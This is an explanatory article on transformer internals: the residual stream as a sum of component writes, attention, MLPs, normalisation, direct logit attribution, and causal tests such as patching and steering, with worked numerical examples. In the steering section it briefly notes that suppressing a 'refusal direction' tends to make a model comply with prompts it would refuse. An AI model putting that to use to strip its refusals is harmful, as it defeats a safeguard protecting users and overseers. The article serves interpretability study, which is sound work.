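# The residual stream, and what the last prompt token reveals about a language model's reply

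## How a transformer reads a prompt and writes a reply

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and each layer of the network adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Once the model has processed a prompt, the vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Researchers can often also use that vector to predict properties of the whole reply, such as its length or whether the answer will be correct, before the model has written any of it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes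 on inside trained networks, want to know why the vector contains this information and whether the later text depends on it.

These models only estimate the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use the chain rule of probability to show that this is enough to write whole texts. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Transformers that work through a text from left to right in this way are called "decoder-only".

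This section follows one short question, "What is the capital of France?", from start to finish through Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its dimensions are public, and newer models are mostly built from variations of the same parts.

### Tokens, chat format and embedding

A separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta took 100,000 of them from an existing tokenizer and added 28,000, mostly to cover languages other than English better. The question becomes seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark.

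The model receives more than those seven tokens. A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so the software has to write the conversation as a single sequence, in a layout called the chat format, with special tokens to mark who is speaking. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.1* uses the same question about France as its example. A start-of-text marker comes first, followed by a header that labels the next stretch as the user's, the question, and an end-of-turn marker. The prompt ends with a header that labels the next stretch as the assistant's, and the model writes what follows. The prompt is 17 tokens long, counting the blank line that the software puts after each header and leaving out the optional system instructions.

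Hugging Face warns that without the closing header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The first puts a pair of tags around the user's message, while the second labels each speaker, and either model does much worse with the wrong tokens.

Next the model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row in the 8B model holds 4,096 numbers learned in training, so the 17 tokens become 17 vectors of that length. At this stage the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text is about France or investment.

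### Attention heads and MLPs

The 17 vectors go through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their outputs to the vector at every position. The *state* at a given token position and layer is the value of the residual stream at that position after that layer.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in this model. A head uses learned matrices to turn each state into three shorter vectors, of 128 numbers here: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position j available to it, and converts the resulting scores into weights:

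aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √128) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √128)

This conversion, called the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix that brings it back to 4,096 numbers, and adds the result to the state at position i. A head at the question mark might put most of its weight on "France" and so bring in information about the country. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves.

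The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time and applies the same calculation at each. It widens the state to 14,336 numbers, passes these through a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096. Llama 3 uses a gated variant, with an extra matrix. In one common account, set out by Ferrando and colleagues, each intermediate number measures how strongly the state matches some pattern, and the MLP adds a vector specific to that number, scaled by its value. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

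Both blocks work on a rescaled copy of the state. Llama's method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This keeps training stable. It affects only the input to each block, so the residual stream keeps its scale.

### The causal mask

When a head updates position i, it can use only position i and the positions before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, exists because the model is trained to predict every token of a text from the ones before it. Without the mask, a head could copy the right answer from the next position.

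The state at "France" can therefore depend on "What is the capital of", but not on the question mark or anything after it. The mask also means that only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a 2026 paper, gives this as the reason to look there first for any computation that needs the full input.

### From the last state to the reply

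After layer 32, every position has a top-layer state, but the model uses only the last position's state to choose the next token. It normalises this state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a column of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry. This gives 128,000 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The same prompt can get different replies because of this random draw.

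So the model computes the first reply token from one vector, the top-layer state at the last prompt token. The other 16 top-layer states also yield predictions, each for the next token in the prompt. Training uses predictions at every position, but the software doesn't need these 16 to write a reply, because the prompt already contains the tokens they predict.

The first token of a reply may reveal little about its content. A reply about France could open with "Paris" or with "The". In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) wanted the next token to be the answer itself, so they had to word their prompts to ask for a single word.

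After the software picks a token, it appends that token to the sequence as position 18. The new token goes through the same 32 layers, and its own top-layer state yields the second token of the reply. The loop repeats until the model produces an end-of-turn marker.

The first 17 positions go through the layers only once. Under the causal mask, a new token cannot change any earlier state, so the software stores each earlier position's keys and values from every layer in a key-value cache. The new token's queries are then used with these stored keys and values. To make the cache smaller, Llama 3's designers had the 32 heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Each token still adds 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per layer, or 65,536 over all 32 layers, which is sixteen times the size of a single state. The total for the France prompt is about 1.1 million numbers. Later tokens get information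 about the prompt from this cache, where the last prompt token has keys and values like any other, and from the reply tokens the model has already produced.

### A last token that is the same for every prompt

If a base model, one without chat training, receives the prompt "The capital of France is", the last prompt token is an ordinary word. In a chat model, the last token is usually part of the chat format. It is the blank line after the assistant header in Llama 3.1, a line break in the Qwen3 models, and the end of the tag that closes the user's message in Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, all rely on this formatting. A chat model has therefore processed the same marker at the start of a great many replies before anyone uses it.

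The last prompt token has the same embedding in every prompt that ends with that token. If attention were switched off at that position, the top-layer state would also be the same whether the user had asked about France or for a love poem, because normalisation and the MLPs work on each position separately. Any information about the prompt's content in the real state must therefore have arrived through attention, even if MLPs have reworked it since. Prompt length is a small exception in some older models, such as GPT-2, which add a vector for the token's position to its embedding, so the starting vector already reflects the length. Llama applies position information to the queries and keys instead, so information about prompt length also arrives through attention.

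Luo and Chatziafratis measured at which layers some of this happens. They gave models a text first and a question after it. The causal mask kept the text's states from depending on the question, so the question could affect what the model took from the text only by changing where later positions attended. They recorded how the last prompt token spread its attention over the text, and compared the spread under two questions, such as what a customer feels and what the customer needs. In every chat-trained model they examined, the difference was close to zero through about the first half of the layers. It rose between 40 and 70 per cent of the way up and fell again at the last layer. In the base versions, the attention weights changed far less with the question, so chat training seems largely responsible for the effect.

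These attention weights picked out relevant words, although attention weights alone do not show how much a head contributed, or what it contributed. Luo and Chatziafratis gave the weights to separate models that turn a text into a single vector and that never received the question. One such model's score for grouping 2,144 *New York Times* articles, by topic under one question and by country under another, rose from 56.7 to 67.2 out of 100. Shuffling the weights within each text removed at least about two thirds of the gain.

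### Probes, activation patching and steering

Much of the research on states relies on three tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some property from a state. For example, they might record the state at the last prompt token for a few thousand prompts, count the tokens in each reply, and fit a linear formula that predicts reply length from the state. If the formula works on new prompts, the state contains information about reply length, but this is only a correlation. Barez and colleagues warn that the later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

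*Activation patching* tests whether a state affects the output. Researchers replace the state with one from another run and observe how the output changes. For example, they could run the France prompt, swap in the state that the same position had when the question was about Italy, and check whether the logit for "Rome" now exceeds the one for "Paris". If it does, the output depends on something in that state. If nothing changes, the state may still matter, because other positions or layers can carry the same information.

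*Steering* is also a causal test. Researchers add a vector v, scaled by a number α, to the residual stream while the model generates, so that a state h becomes h + αv. To get a vector for refusal, for example, they can average the states over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding this vector tends to make the model refuse, and suppressing its direction tends to make it comply. These effects show that the direction can influence the reply. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at a refusal because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the added vector may work through pathways other than the intended one.

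## The residual stream as a sum of what every component writes

A component (an attention head or an MLP) *reads* the residual stream when it takes the stream as input, and *writes* to it when it adds its output. Because writing is addition, the state at any position equals the token's embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have written there. Researchers can therefore split the state back into those parts, and split the score of each possible next token the same way.

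### The sum in full

If x is the state at one position, a block f replaces it with x + f(x). Each layer does this twice. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the standard equations for layer l:

x_mid = x_(l−1) + Attention(norm(x_(l−1)))

x_l = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that each block applies to its own copy of the state. The attention block also takes in the states at earlier positions, which this shorthand leaves out. Nothing multiplies or overwrites x itself, so substituting each line into the next, from the first layer to the last, gives

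top-layer state = embedding + all attention-head writes + all MLP writes

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, the top-layer state is the sum of 1,057 vectors: one from the embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLPs. The last prompt token of a chat model always has the same embedding, so any difference between two prompts' states at that token comes from the other 1,056 vectors.

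Many of these vectors can be split further. An MLP's write splits into one part for each of its 14,336 intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons, and a head's write splits into one part for each position it attends to. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this splitting to trace changes in a token's score back to individual input tokens. For the 17-token prompt about France, each head's write at the last prompt token is a sum of 17 parts, including one from the position of "France".

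The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer describes attention differently. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that vector by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same answer as adding up separate heads. The output matrix W can be cut into blocks of columns, one block per head, and then

W × (r₁ stacked on r₂ stacked on …) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

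Suppose two heads produce one number each, 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying the stacked vector (3, 5) by the matrix gives (3, 5, 11), and so does adding 3 × (1, 0, 2) to 5 × (0, 1, 1). Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

The sum is exact, but the model is still a nonlinear function of the prompt. Each component uses a softmax or some other nonlinear function to compute its write from what it reads, so changing an early write also changes later ones. The sum shows what each component added in one run, but finding out what would happen without that component requires a causal test.

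### Where the idea comes from

The form x + f(x) is older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, which developed LSTMs and highway networks, and then to ResNets. Highway networks, introduced in 2015, use a learned gate to mix each layer's output with its unchanged input. ResNets, which other researchers designed for image recognition later that year, drop the gate and add the input back. Both designs let researchers train much deeper networks, because the training signal can travel back through the additions without fading. Each layer only has to learn the difference between its input and the desired output, and this difference is the "residual" in the name.

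Transformers kept the addition used in earlier networks such as ResNets. Elhage and colleagues note that ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the running sum or at the point where a layer reads it, whereas transformer components, apart from normalisation, read from the sum and write to it through plain matrix multiplication. They credit earlier work with most of this mathematics and describe their own contribution as using it to reverse-engineer trained models.

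Many researchers called these vectors "embeddings", which suggests that each one describes its own token. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. The vector at the last token of a chat prompt is an extreme case of this.

### Whether single coordinates mean anything

We can rotate the 4,096-dimensional space of states without changing the model's output. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation, all the numbers in every state change, but each block receives the same input as before. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no *privileged basis*. Nothing in the architecture gives the 1,350th number in a state, for example, more meaning than any other direction (a weighted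 combination of all the coordinates). An MLP's neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

Trained models do not quite behave this way. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6. They also measured kurtosis, a more general measure that is high when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis of a state's coordinates should be about 3. It was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same states.

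They then ruled out two explanations. The model's normalisation treats some directions slightly differently, but a version without this flaw produced the same outliers. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating a finished model barely changed its loss (its average prediction error). Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the blocks did as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3.

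That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's own history of gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates this way. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

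*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a smaller calculation. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result only by rounding error. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs did not affect Adam's result, as expected of a method that handles each coordinate separately.

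So the symmetry holds for the architecture, and the outliers seem to be a by-product of training. However, the direct comparison of the two algorithms used a very small language model. Anyone who studies states should still look for directions rather than single coordinates, and check that a few huge coordinates don't dominate measures such as the distance between two states.

### Connections between distant layers

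A component in layer 30 can read what a component in layer 3 wrote, because that output is still a term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which the early component writes by the matrix through which the later one reads. They call the result *virtual weights*, which measure how strongly the two components are connected. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes along (0, 1, 0), and a neuron in layer 30 reads by taking the dot product of the state with (0.5, 3, 0). The virtual weight is 3, so each unit of activity in the first neuron adds 3 to the input of the second.

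This calculation leaves out the rescaling before each read, which multiplies the connection by a factor that varies from state to state. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

Their best-known example of such a connection is the *induction head*, which they found in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. At each position, a head in the first layer writes which token came just before. A head in the second layer reads this information through its keys and needs it to find positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and now reaches "Ada" again, the second head attends to "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next token.

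Components can pass information to one another in a form that doesn't correspond to output words. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) trained a 12-layer model of the same design as GPT-2 Small and compared what components in the middle of the network write with what later components read. When Oskin described both in terms of the states that tokens typically produce at the reading layer, the two correlated at +0.28, and real connections scored higher than random ones in 76 per cent of cases. When Oskin described the writes by the output words they would promote, the correlation was −0.02, so this description missed connections that the first had detected.

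### Limited room, and writes that erase other writes

A head in Llama 3.1 8B moves values of 128 numbers, so everything it writes lies in a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. Two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, and a later component can read from one and not the other. A write stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the dimensions of the stream to memory, or to the bandwidth of a communication channel.

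The residual stream doesn't have enough dimensions to give every component its own subspace. Only 32 subspaces of 128 dimensions fit into 4,096 without overlapping, so the heads of a single layer could fill the stream. The MLPs would need far more room. Elhage and colleagues consider a 50-layer model whose MLPs have the usual four neurons for each dimension of the stream. At layer 25, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons per dimension, and so do the later ones. All the information that passes between them at one position has to fit into one state. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio halfway up is about 56. Models can get around the limit to some extent by using directions that are only almost perpendicular, since a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of these. Researchers call this *superposition*, and it causes some interference between the things stored.

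Oskin's measurements suggest that such counts may overstate the crowding. The 12-layer model used only about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. This left enough room for a randomly chosen direction to carry a signal between two components that Oskin added by hand. Larger models may use their streams differently.

Because space in the residual stream is scarce, Elhage and colleagues expected some components to free it by erasing what earlier ones wrote. They saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons write in almost exactly the opposite direction to the one they read, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current position and write back a negative version of what they read there.

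Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer model that remove most of what an earlier head wrote. They measured how much of a write b is present in a vector a with the *projection ratio*, (a · b) / |b|². The ratio is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is, and a component that writes in the opposite direction has a negative ratio. For the write of one first-layer head, the ratio in the stream stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91 per cent of the earlier head's write.

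Janiak and colleagues also checked whether these six heads were responding to the first head's output or only happened to write in the opposite direction. When they removed that output from the input to the six heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91 after that block, so the erasure depended on the first head's output. They stress that this was one head in one small model.

In Oskin's model, early writes also faded. A write added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. So researchers may learn little about the final state from a term in the sum if later terms have cancelled most of it.

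### Splitting a token's score into contributions

The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the top-layer state with that token's column of the unembedding matrix. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, each component therefore makes a separate contribution to the score:

contribution of component c to token w = (write of c) · (unembedding vector of w)

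This split is called *direct logit attribution*. It counts what a write contributes directly to the final state, but not its effects on what later components write. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a whole state from the middle of the network.

A three-dimensional model is enough to show the calculation. Its embedding, two heads in successive layers, and one MLP write the vectors below. The unembedding vector is (0, 1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 0) for "Rome".

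| Component | Write | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Head A | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| MLP | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | (2, 1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Paris's logit ends up 1 higher than Rome's. Head A adds as much to Paris as the MLP does, but it raises Rome by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Head B adds nothing to Paris but widens the gap in its favor by lowering Rome. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Ferrando and colleagues therefore extend the method to the difference between two tokens' logits.

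Head B also removes half of what head A wrote, so its projection ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. In a real model, erasure like this can make the attribution misleading. Janiak and colleagues found that when the first-layer head they studied appeared to raise the score of one of the model's top two tokens relative to the other, the erasing heads tended to have the opposite effect. On average, they cancelled about 61 per cent of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

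They then built prompts on which the method fails. One was about an object in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". That contribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with input from unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. What it wrote happened to line up with the unembedding vector for "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other high-scoring heads, as it should for heads that use the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, and also using activation patching.

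Contributions cancel on a much larger scale in language models than in the three-dimensional example, where the negative contribution to Paris's lead is as large as the lead itself. Oskin split token scores in 18 models into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total, and to twenty times the net total in Oskin's own model.

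With this much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on the counting rule, and means little unless the rule is stated. Oskin ranked the 46,080 components of that model by their contribution. It took 53 of them to reach 90 per cent of the net score, but 23,971 to reach 90 per cent of the sum of all contributions with their signs ignored. Oskin argues for using the net score, because most of the opposing contributions maintain the stream rather than push towards a different answer. In support of this, about three quarters of what a layer added was a fixed linear function of the state it received, whatever the model was about to predict.

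### What normalisation changes

Explanations of the residual sum often leave out normalisation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do to keep their equations simple. The model does apply it, however, once more between the top-layer state and the unembedding. For the state (2, 1, 3), the root mean square is √((4 + 1 + 9)/3), or about 2.16. Dividing by it gives roughly (0.93, 0.46, 1.39). (The learned constant for each coordinate can be merged into the unembedding vectors, so the example leaves it out.)

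Paris now scores 1.85 and Rome 1.39. The four contributions to Paris's lead change from −1, 0, 1 and 1 to −0.46, 0, 0.46 and 0.46, so the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.46. Paris still scores higher, and the contributions keep their proportions. But if these were the only two tokens, the probability of Paris would fall from 73 to 61 per cent.

The divisor depends on every component, so removing one would change it, but direct logit attribution treats it as fixed at 2.16. Without the embedding, for example, the state is (1, 1, 3) and the divisor is 1.91. Paris's lead then rises by 0.58, whereas the attribution implies a rise of 0.46.

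A single token's score can mislead even more. The attribution credits the MLP with 0.93 of Paris's score of 1.85, but subtracting the MLP's write raises that score to 2, because it leaves (1, 1, 1), for which the divisor is 1. Rome's score also rises to 2, so Paris loses its lead. Oskin found the same problem in real models. Removing components shrinks the state, so the final normalisation divides by less and all the logits grow. In GPT-2, this made the measured effect of removing helpful components negative. Oskin therefore measures the predicted token's lead over its strongest competitor.

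Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that comes from treating the divisor as fixed. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's write from the final state and normalised again. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. They then retrained the model, replacing each normalisation step by step with a fixed divisor. The retrained model had zero error, as follows from the algebra, and predicted text only slightly worse. These figures are for a single token's logit, where changing the divisor causes the largest error.

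Some components may affect the output mainly by changing the divisor. Suppose that another neuron in the three-dimensional model writes (2, −2, 2). This vector is perpendicular to both unembedding vectors, so it contributes nothing directly to either city's logit. But it changes the state to (4, −1, 5) and raises the divisor to 3.74, which cuts Paris's lead from 0.46 to 0.27 and its probability from 61 to 57 per cent.

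Earlier work had found neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 models that appear to work like this, and named them confidence neurons. They write large vectors that affect all logits about equally. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of each of the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the model's predictions got worse, but the same change had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, though they suspect that losing these neurons was only part of the reason. This matters for predicting from a state whether a reply will be correct, because a component can change the model's confidence while contributing almost nothing to any particular word.

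### Pre-norm and post-norm

The plain sum holds only if nothing acts on the running total between one addition and the next. That depends on where the designers put the normalisation:

pre-norm: x + f(norm(x))

post-norm: norm(x + f(x))

In a pre-norm transformer, normalisation does not change the stream, so every write reaches the top layer at its original size, and the final normalisation divides them all by the same number. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers applied normalisation at the output of each block, while modern ones apply it before each block. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, also describe pre-norm as the arrangement in modern transformers. Llama 3.1 uses it, so its top-layer state is the sum of 1,057 vectors.

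In a post-norm transformer, each normalisation rescales everything written so far. After two blocks with divisors s₁ and s₂, the state is

embedding/(s₁s₂) + first write/(s₁s₂) + second write/s₂

If the three-dimensional model normalised after every addition and its components still wrote the same vectors, by the end it would have divided the embedding and head A's write by 2.30, head B's write by 1.78 and the MLP's write by 2.23. The final state would still be a sum of these vectors, but with weights that change from prompt to prompt. LayerNorm, which many early transformers used, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates each time. Researchers can still split such a state into what each component contributed, but they have to record every divisor.

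In some models, such as Google's PaLM, the attention block and the MLP of a layer read the same state at the same time, so the MLP's input doesn't include what the attention heads in that layer write. The plain sum still holds, because both blocks add their output to the stream. It has to be changed for designs that apply learned weights to the writes or divide the stream into several.

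## What the sum does and does not tell about cause

The top-layer state is a sum of terms. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to treating each term as a separate cause of the reply for that reason. If the terms were separate causes, researchers could study the components one at a time and add up the results. Hewitt often hears people cite the stream's linearity as a reason to trust tools such as steering.

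### The argument and its premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. The top-layer state is the sum of the embedding and every component's write.
2. A token's score is a linear function of that state, so each write adds its own amount to the score.
3. Each component would write the same vector whatever the other components wrote.

If all of these were true, removing a component would change the score by exactly the amount it contributed, and removing two would change it by the sum of their contributions.

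The first two premises hold in a pre-norm model as long as the divisor in the final normalization stays fixed. The third is false because later components compute their outputs from what earlier components wrote to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues nearly make the full argument when they describe the stream's "deeply linear structure" and say that the terms for separate paths "can be reasoned about independently". The second claim is about a one-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Even there, they must record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second to make the scores a linear function of the input tokens. They add that this approach does not carry over to MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

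### Direct and total effects

The three-dimensional model from the previous section is enough to show the problem. Its embedding was (1, 0, 0), head A wrote (0, 2, 0), head B wrote (0, −1, 1) and the MLP wrote (1, 0, 2), which put Paris 1 ahead of Rome. Now suppose that the MLP computes its write from the state x that it reads:

MLP write = relu(x₂ − 0.5) × (2, 0, 4)

Here x₂ is the second coordinate of the state, and relu turns negative numbers into zero. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore normalisation and assume each head writes the same vector whenever it is present. The MLP reads (1, 1, 1), so the relu gives 0.5 and the MLP writes (1, 0, 2), as before.

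Head A raises Paris and Rome equally, so its direct contribution to the lead is 0. But without head A, the MLP reads (1, −1, 1), the relu gives 0 and the MLP writes nothing. Both cities then score 0, so Paris loses its lead. Head B contributes 1 to the lead, yet removing it makes the lead larger, because the MLP then reads (1, 2, 0) and writes three times as much.

| Removed | MLP then writes | Paris minus Rome | Direct effect | Total effect |
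|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | | |
| Head A | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Head B | (3, 0, 6) | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Both heads | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The names in the last two columns come from causal inference. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains them with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. If we change A and let C respond, the change in B is the *total effect*. If we change only the value that A passes directly to B, the change in B is the *direct effect*. The total effects in the table do not add up either, since −1 for head A and +1 for head B sum to 0, but removing both heads lowers the lead by 2.

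Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect. Researchers can measure its total effect by patching it and letting the rest of the model respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that a component can have a direct effect on the next token only if it writes at the position that produces that token. A head that writes at "France" in the prompt about France therefore has no direct effect on the first reply token. Its contribution has to reach the last prompt token through later attention heads.

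The two measures also differ greatly in real models. McGrath and colleagues studied a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. When they replaced the output of an early layer, the total effect on the model's top token was large, but the direct effect was close to zero. The effects of the last few layers were almost entirely direct, because there are few later layers for them to influence.

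### Hewitt's objection and the success of steering

Suppose we arrange the embedding and all the writes at one position as the columns of a matrix H. The state is then H multiplied by a column of ones, and in this sense it is linear in the writes. Now add a vector v to the state at some layer, as researchers do when they steer a model. The sum might suggest that a later state becomes the old one plus v, or at least plus some simple function of v. Hewitt answers that neither is the case, because every component after that layer reads a changed state and so writes something different:

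new state = old state + v + changes in all the later writes

The sum does not limit the last term. Hewitt attributes these changes mostly to the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and to normalisation, and partly to attention heads, which also use information from other positions.

We can see this in the three-dimensional model by adding (0, t, 0) to the state just before the MLP. This vector raises both cities' scores equally, so the sum alone predicts no change in the lead, but the lead becomes 2 × relu(0.5 + t). It rises from 1 to 3 if t is 1, and is 0 for any t of −0.5 or below.

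Hewitt adds that this kind of linearity does not depend on residual connections. In a network without them, each layer's output replaces the previous one, but the state is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. If such a sum made transformers linear in a useful way, it would do the same for every neural network.

Hewitt objects to the claim that each component at least reads and writes linearly, arguing that starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function any more linear. He also argues that an MLP's write is not a weighted sum of fixed vectors, because he places a normalisation after the MLP. This second argument does not apply to models like Llama, which normalise only the MLP's input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the write in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral as exactly such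 a weighted sum, with one fixed vector per neuron. Hewitt's objection still holds for these models, since each neuron's weight depends nonlinearly on the state.

Adding vectors to the stream often does what researchers hope, and Hewitt calls these results fascinating. But they are findings about trained models, and the architecture does not guarantee them. He suggests that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through well. On this view, researchers have to judge each method by how well it works, because they cannot infer that from the architecture.

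Ahmad and colleagues give some evidence of how later components respond to additive changes in the stream. They asked four chat-trained models whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer. This is an additive intervention, because changing a neuron's activity adds a multiple of its fixed vector to the stream. The contributions of later components changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the results at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). The response levelled off past the opposite statement's value.

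The three-dimensional model behaves similarly. The lead changes by 2 for each unit of t while the MLP stays active, and then stops changing. Someone who tried only small values of t would think the whole model was linear. In an online discussion, Shinkle mentions plateaus in real models, which are apparently stretches where moving from one state towards another hardly changes the output.

Patching, like steering, may work through unintended pathways. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* describes cases where patching a few directions inside an MLP layer changes the output, even though patching the entire layer does not. One explanation is that the patch activates a normally dormant pathway, but Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this.

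### The factorised and unravelled views

Researchers sometimes expand a transformer into paths from input to output, and it is easy to confuse two versions of this idea. In *The residual expansion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the author proposed writing the whole model as a sum over paths. For a model with one attention block and one MLP, the proposal was

output = x + Att(x) + MLP(x) + MLP(Att(x))

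Joseph Miller, an interpretability researcher, replied that this is wrong because the MLP is nonlinear. The MLP reads x and Att(x) together, so the last two terms should be a single term, MLP(x + Att(x)). The post's author accepted the correction.

The same mistake is easy to make in the three-dimensional model. The MLP would write (3, 0, 6) if it read only head A's write, and nothing if it read only the embedding or only head B's write. These results add up to (3, 0, 6), which is three times what the MLP actually writes.

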